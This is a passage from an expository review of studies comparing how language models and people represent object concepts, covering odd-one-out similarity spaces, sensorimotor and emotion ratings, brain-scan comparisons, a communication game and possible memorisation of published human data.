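The first three rows show how well each set of vectors predicts answers from its own source, so they don't measure agreement between models and people. Du and colleagues report that the models' vectors reach 87% and 86% of the best possible accuracy, but those figures include the 33.3% accuracy that guessing would achieve. Both sets cover about 74% of the distance from guessing to the best possible accuracy, compared with 91% for people's vectors. Sixty-six non-negative dimensions evidently describe the models' answers less well than people's.

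The researchers estimated the ceilings by asking each model the same 1,000 questions 14 to 25 times, with its randomness setting close to zero. Repeated answers should then be almost identical, so it is odd that ChatGPT-3.5 gave its most common answer only about 65% of the time.

The researchers correlated the models' dimensions with the human ones across the 1,854 objects. They found a human counterpart, with a correlation above 0.4, for 31 of ChatGPT-3.5's dimensions and 42 of Gemini's. These matches are not due to chance, since the best of 66 unrelated dimensions would reach only about 0.06. But two dimensions that correlate at 0.4 share just 16% of their variation, and many of the pairs may be only loosely related.

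Dimensions for animals, food, electronics and transport appeared in all three spaces. The models also had narrower dimensions that the human space lacked, such as headwear, livestock and frozen treats. The human space had dimensions for white, red, black and several shapes that were missing or weak in the models. These differences affected individual choices. In one triplet, people relied on the colour red, while ChatGPT-3.5 relied on whether the objects were protective.

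ChatGPT-3.5's lack of colour dimensions may be due more to the test than to the model. The model read definitions that didn't describe the photographs, and Stoinski and colleagues also found no colour dimensions when people judged nouns. Du and colleagues report that descriptions of the particular images bring the model's choices closer to people's. Gemini's results are stronger evidence of a difference between models and people, because Gemini saw the same photographs as people and still had no separate dimensions for red or black.

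The researchers also compared the spaces with brain scans of people looking at photographs of natural scenes. In an RSA over small patches of the brain, ChatGPT-3.5's dimensions did about 60% as well as the human ones, and Gemini's about 85%. When a regression predicted the activity at each point from the dimensions, these figures rose to 90% and nearly 100%. We would expect this if the models' dimensions held most of the relevant information but weighted it differently. However, neither model judged the scenes. The researchers trained a separate program to estimate each dimension's value for a new picture, so some of the match with the brain may come from the visual features the program uses.

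Newer models have long since replaced both, so the missing dimensions can't be taken as limits of language models in general. Du and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on 2,171 triplets and found that it still differed notably from people, but fitting a space of 1,854 objects takes far more answers than that.

### Answers and activations from the same model

With open models, Du and colleagues could compare both kinds of evidence with people's similarities for 48 objects:

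| Model | From answers | From activations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (text) | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Qwen2-VL (text and images) | 0.70 | 0.42 |

Llama 3.1's answers and activations agree with human judgements about equally well, but they correlate with each other at only 0.55. They therefore probably capture partly different aspects of those judgements.

Qwen2-VL's answers may have seemed more human-like than its activations because the activations came from the last layer of its visual branch, while the answers also passed through its language model, which could add knowledge about the objects. A fairer comparison would also take activations from several layers of the language model after it has processed the image.

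There are also general reasons to expect a gap. The cosine between two activation vectors includes every direction at its existing weight, even those that represent grammar or the position of a word. When the model answers a question about similarity, later layers can select the relevant information. This resembles the reweighting that brings vision networks closer to human similarity judgments, except that researchers don't fit the weights.

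Activations can still match human data well when researchers choose them carefully. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) examined the vectors language models form when inferring which concept fits a context. These vectors predicted human judgements and aligned with patterns of brain activity, although the models had learned by predicting text.

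*The Grounding Gap* (2026) found that when 21 models listed properties of abstract concepts, their lists differed consistently from people's in how they connected the concepts to bodily, emotional and social experience. But sparse autoencoders found features related to these kinds of experience inside Gemma models. A feature may be present inside a model yet have little influence on the properties the model lists.

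### Which open models agree with people most

In *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*, Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025) tested 77 open models with 100 million to 42 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). They used the models' answers because there is no general method for finding where each model holds its knowledge of concepts.

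The study used 128 objects from THINGS that varied in familiarity, size, and whether they were alive or artificial. Each model answered about 35,000 questions about which of two objects was more similar to a third. A program then placed the objects in a 30-dimensional space so that the distances between them matched the answers as closely as possible. Thirty dimensions were enough to keep over 95% of the variation in the human SPOSE vectors.

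The researchers estimated that they needed at least 26,900 answers per model. For 128 objects and 30 dimensions, their printed formula, n × d × (log₂ n)², gives about 188,000. Without the square, it gives 128 × 30 × 7 = 26,880, so the square is probably a misprint and 35,000 answers were enough.

Each model's score was the R² after its space was fitted to the human one with a Procrustes rotation, a shift and a rescaling. By chance, even two unrelated spaces with 128 objects and 30 equally important dimensions would have an R² of about 0.17, or less if a few dimensions dominate. This hardly affects comparisons between models, because all of them had the same objects and number of dimensions.

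| Ingredient | Relation to R² on its own | After accounting for the others |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction tuning | higher | higher |
| Length of the model's internal vectors | r = 0.54 | higher |
| Number of attention heads | r = 0.52 | lower |
| Number of parameters | r = 0.45 | no clear effect |
| Width of the feed-forward layers | r = 0.40 | higher |
| Longest text the model can take | r = 0.35 | higher |
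| Amount of training text | r = 0.33 | no clear effect |
| Size of the attention matrices | r = 0.30 | no clear effect |
| Training on images | no clear effect | lower |

Attention heads are the parts of a layer that combine information from different words, and feed-forward layers process each word's vector separately. Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, was the strongest predictor in the combined regression. The paper's abstract also lists the size of the attention matrices among the strongest predictors, but the regression doesn't support that claim.

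Large models tend to have more of all these factors, so it is hard to separate the factors' effects by comparing existing models. This overlap may explain the reversal for attention heads. Studdiford and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is correlational and that they had few multimodal models, so the negative result for images is tentative. Most of the main relationships did reappear with 213 emotion words.

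Instruction tuning might improve the answers without changing how the model represents objects. A model that hasn't learned to follow instructions may represent a lion as more like a tiger than a banjo, yet still continue the prompt with something irrelevant, so its answers would produce a disordered space. The scores also correlated at 0.68 with a benchmark of instruction following. Studdiford and colleagues conclude that tuning brings the model's representations closer to people's, but to show this they would need to compare activations from the same model before and after tuning.

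Two reference scores support some caution about the models' answers. The fastText word embeddings, which the researchers used without asking the model any questions, agreed with the human space notably well for such a small model. Several open models also scored higher than GPT-5.4, a much more capable model from OpenAI. Across the open models, general ability correlates with human-like similarity judgements at between 0.36 and 0.74, depending on the benchmark, but a more capable model doesn't necessarily judge similarity more like people do.

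Agreement also appeared higher for furniture and containers than for animals and food. These differences could partly reflect how many objects each category contains, because a 30-dimensional space can be rotated to fit a small group of objects more easily than a large one.

### Ratings of senses, movement and emotion

Ratings of individual properties can show which ones a model gets right, whereas similarity judgements mix many properties together. In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) had GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM and Gemini rate about 4,442 words on 18 dimensions and compared the answers with human ratings. Seven of the dimensions come from the Glasgow Norms and don't directly concern the senses or movement. They include how pleasant, exciting or concrete a word is. The other 11 come from the Lancaster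 Norms and cover six senses, including the sense of what is happening inside the body, and actions with five parts of the body.

Each model received the human instructions and rated the words four times. The researchers then asked whether the model agreed with individual people less than people agreed with each other. This table counts the dimensions on which they found no evidence that it did:

| Dimensions | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Gemini | PaLM |
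|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-sensorimotor (7) | 7 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Sensory (6) | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Motor (5) | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The standard is lenient. If two people's ratings typically correlate at 0.36, the average over many people correlates at √0.36 = 0.60 with each of them. A model that correlates with individuals at 0.40 would pass the test but fall well short of the 0.60 that the human average reaches.

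RSA gave slightly different results. For the ChatGPT models, the correlation with people's RDMs was only about 0.02 lower for the senses than for the non-sensorimotor dimensions, but about 0.21 lower for movement. For the Google models, it was about 0.23 lower for the senses and 0.22 lower for movement. Neither family therefore exactly fits the steady decline from non-sensorimotor to sensory to motor that Xu and colleagues describe.

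Training on images may explain some of GPT-4's advantage over GPT-3.5, which learned only from text. GPT-4 improved most on dimensions that are closely related to vision in human ratings. The strength of that relation accounted for 70% of the variation in its gains across the 18 dimensions, compared with 26% for Gemini's gains over the text-only PaLM. Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025), in *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, welcome such comparisons as a way to separate what different kinds of experience contribute to concepts. But GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 differ in much more than images, and isolating the effect of images would require training the same model with and without them.

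Concreteness could also explain some of the agreement. Concrete words get higher ratings for vision and touch, so a model that only distinguished concrete words from abstract ones would partly match human ratings on both. Xu and colleagues recalculated the correlation for each dimension after controlling for human concreteness ratings. The new values correlated at 0.93 with the originals, so dimensions with strong or weak agreement generally stayed that way. This figure doesn't measure how much of the agreement concreteness explains, because the two sets would correlate perfectly even if every value had fallen by half.

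They also sorted the words by concreteness and divided them into groups of 100. Agreement with people did not differ overall between concrete and abstract words, though it may have been higher for concrete words on the sensory dimensions. Concreteness varies little within each group, so the agreement within groups can't come mainly from separating concrete words from abstract ones.

*Contextualized sensorimotor norms* describes a study in which training models on some of the Lancaster ratings substantially improved their sensorimotor judgements. The training may have given the models new information about the senses or taught them to use information they already had.

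#### Ten dimensions and a storyteller's brain

In *Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations* (June 2026), Hong, Shao and Feng asked 20 people and five models to rate 766 Mandarin nouns and verbs on ten dimensions: perception, motor, space, time, socialness, animacy, emotion, attention, causality and drive. The models ranged from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1 and included DeepSeek-v3.

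Hong and colleagues' RSA is unusual in that the items in each RDM are the ten dimensions and the words are the measurements. It tests whether, for example, emotion and socialness ratings vary together across words for a model as they do for people. As with the derived Binder vectors, shuffling whole sets of ratings among the words would leave these relations unchanged. They therefore also correlated the model and human ratings on each dimension word by word, which tests whether the right words get the right values.

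On both measures, agreement was generally higher for the models the researchers ranked as larger. OpenAI hasn't published the sizes of these models, so the ranking relies on outside estimates and is better treated as a rough order of capability. In the word-by-word test, agreement on emotion and animacy did not clearly improve. The models may still have done well on these dimensions, because any that GPT-3.5 already rated well would have little room to improve.

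Brain recordings provide a separate test of the word ratings. One person told eight stories while a scanner recorded the magnetic fields from the speaker's brain, and 22 people later listened to the recordings in the scanner. The researchers used the ratings to predict the speaker's brain activity, then used that prediction to predict each listener's. Ratings from all five models worked better than random numbers, and their overall accuracy didn't differ significantly from that of the human ratings.

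Yet the accuracy came from different patterns across brain areas and time. From these patterns, a program could tell results based on human ratings from those based on any model's ratings. The models' patterns differed most from the human one on animacy. On emotion, the models' results overlapped least with what the human ratings had already explained, and newer models did no better. Hong and colleagues suggest that these dimensions depend on social and bodily experience, which text conveys only partly.

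This seems to conflict with Xu and colleagues, who found the best agreement on dimensions such as pleasantness and excitement. But they compared ratings, while this study compares how ratings predict the activity of two brains. That method is sensitive to how a model spaces its ratings as well as to which words it ranks highest. Because there was only one speaker, some of the patterns may also be specific to that person's brain or way of telling stories.

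### When consistent answers are no better than random ones

Each model in these studies gave fairly similar ratings when asked again. People sometimes take such consistency as a sign that a model understands its task. Huynh tested this idea in September 2026 with a communication game built from THINGS objects and human ratings of them. The experiment shows how researchers can misinterpret a model's answers without a suitable baseline, though it doesn't compare similarity spaces.

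A player sees two lists of ten objects, knows which object from each list belongs to a secret pair, and must help another player find the pair by choosing a description from a fixed menu. If the pair is a grapefruit and a faucet, "about the size of a football" fits best, but it also fits 468 of the 1,118 objects in the game's vocabulary. "About the size of a chicken egg" fits the pair less well but gives the other player more information here, because it fits only 231 of the objects.

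Let f(o, h) be how well description o fits pair h, with the fit of the worse-matching object counting for the pair. If every pair is equally likely at first, the other player should give the true pair h* a probability of

P(h* | o) = f(o, h*) / Σ_h f(o, h)

after receiving the description. Huynh rescaled this probability for each puzzle so that the most informative description scores 1 and the least informative scores 0. On the main set of 125 puzzles about size, always choosing the best-fitting description scores 0.69 on average, and choosing at random scores 0.46.

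Seven small open models, none larger than 8 billion parameters, played the game. Huynh calculated the probability each model gave to every description, applied a correction, and picked the description with the highest result, rather than having the models write a reply. This is a third kind of evidence, closer to an answer than to an activation. It depends on the correction, because three reasonable ways of calculating the score led to the same description only about 60% of the time.

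That gave 21 results, one for each combination of model and method. In all 21, the model's choices depended on the objects more than its general preference for certain descriptions could explain. But the scores ranged only from 0.46 to 0.67, and eight were statistically indistinguishable from random choice. In five cases, the chosen descriptions fitted the secret pair worse than random ones would. How strongly a model responded to the objects correlated only weakly (0.30) with how far its score was from random.

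The random baseline shows that a score of 0.50 does not put a model halfway to the ideal strategy. A simple comparison of embeddings, which takes no account of the other player, scored 0.64 and beat 15 of the 21 results. Six of the eight near-random results came from the two models without instruction tuning, which fits Studdiford and colleagues' finding that such models give less human-like answers.

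The result covers only small models and one of the four properties Huynh tried, because the models barely responded to the objects on the other three. The study has not yet tested people, who might also choose almost at random in the harder puzzles. With 125 puzzles, a result that is indistinguishable from chance could still be slightly better than chance.

Huynh also labelled the descriptions with letters and had the models choose a letter. These choices carried no measurable information about the objects, and in 11 of 32 tests the model chose the same letter every time. Odd-one-out studies that ask for a letter could therefore greatly underestimate the information a model has about objects.

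### Training a model on SPOSE dimensions

In *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition*, E, Du and colleagues (2026) tried to make multimodal models choose more as people do by training them on reasons as well as choices. For each human choice, they used Mahner and colleagues' removal method to find the SPOSE dimension that mattered most. A language model then wrote a short explanation based on that dimension. The researchers trained Qwen3-VL, a family of open models that take images, to produce the explanation and then the choice. They mixed about 80,000 of these examples with 228,000 from general image tasks.

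They tested the models on 453,642 held-out triplets:

| Qwen3-VL version | Immediate answer | Step-by-step answer | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 41.5% | 53.4% | 56.8% |
| 8B | 40.5% | 52.3% | 57.0% |
| 30B | 37.1% | 55.4% | 56.2% |

The trained models' accuracy is about two thirds of the way from chance to the human noise ceiling of 68.7%, and SPOSE's is nearly nine tenths of the way. Centaur, a language model trained to predict people's behaviour in psychology experiments, reached 52.0%.

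How the researchers asked the question affected the results more than training did. When the models had to answer immediately with a letter, they scored not far above chance, and the largest of the three, the 30B model, did worst. It did best when the models could reason first. A concept space fitted to the immediate answers would probably make the 30B model look the least human-like, even though its weights were the same in both conditions.

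Training added 3.4 and 4.7 percentage points to the step-by-step scores of the two smaller models, but only 0.8 to that of the largest. An older model, Qwen2.5-VL, scored 56.6% on a sixth of the triplets without the training and 59.3% with it. The correlation between that model's similarities among 48 objects and people's also rose, from 0.73 to 0.81.

It isn't clear that the reasons produced these gains. The main comparison doesn't include a model trained on the same human choices without reasons, and such a model might have improved as much. The reasons were also inferred from SPOSE, because the workers who made the choices never explained them. Telling the untrained 4B model which dimension mattered lowered its accuracy from 53.4% to 49.0%. The held-out triplets are new combinations of familiar objects, so they don't test whether the models would judge new objects more like people do.

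The effects on other abilities were mixed. Scores rose by 3.1 to 4.3 points on MMMU, a benchmark of university-level questions with images. They fell on MMBench, a broader test of visual understanding, by 0.05 points for the 8B model, 1.6 for the 4B and 3.6 for the 30B. The general examples in the training data could have caused part of either change, so the MMMU gains aren't good evidence that human-like dimensions improve reasoning.

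E and colleagues also compared the models' internal activations for photographs of scenes with brain scans of people viewing the same scenes, and report closer agreement after training. But before drawing the brain maps, they replaced any decreases in agreement with values close to zero, because they considered the decreases tiny and due to noise. The maps therefore can't show where training reduced agreement.

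The transformed SigLIP activations in the AligNet study still predict people's choices better, at 61.7%. The test sets differ, but the comparison suggests that a model doesn't use all the information inside it when it writes an answer.

### Could the models have memorised the human data?

The human ratings and choices in most of these studies were on the internet before the newer models were trained. A model trained on a table of ratings could reproduce some of them without representing the concepts as people do. This objection applies most directly to rating tasks, where the answer to each question, such as how pleasant people find "flower", is a published number.

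Xu and colleagues repeated some of their tests with other collections of human ratings. For pleasantness, GPT-3.5's correlation with human ratings was 0.83 in the alternative collection and 0.90 in the Glasgow Norms, so the result doesn't depend on one set of ratings or one wording of the question. This is weaker evidence against memorisation, because the alternative ratings were also public, and a model that had memorised one collection would do well on the other.

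The ChatGPT models did much worse on the motor ratings in the Lancaster Norms than on the sensory ratings. The norms contain both kinds of rating for the same words, so a model that had memorised them should do about equally well on both. The models may still have remembered some of the ratings, but wholesale copying would not produce this gap.

Hong and colleagues' human ratings appeared in 2026, after the release of all five models they tested, so the models' training data can't have included them. It could have included similar ratings, since Wang and colleagues had already published Chinese ratings for movement, socialness, emotion, time and space. Kolling and colleagues' new ratings of words in sentences are a better safeguard against this overlap.

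A model that had memorised individual odd-one-out choices could exceed the noise ceiling. Qwen3-VL was more than ten percentage points below it, even after training on other triplets from the same collection. Memorised choices therefore can't account for much of its performance, though it may have learned from published descriptions of the SPOSE dimensions.

Training on published ratings could change a model's internal vectors as well as its answers, so using activations doesn't remove the problem. To test both, researchers could collect new human judgements about unfamiliar objects after a model's release and compare its agreement on those objects with its agreement on equally varied objects from THINGS. Much lower agreement on the new objects would suggest that the published data had helped.
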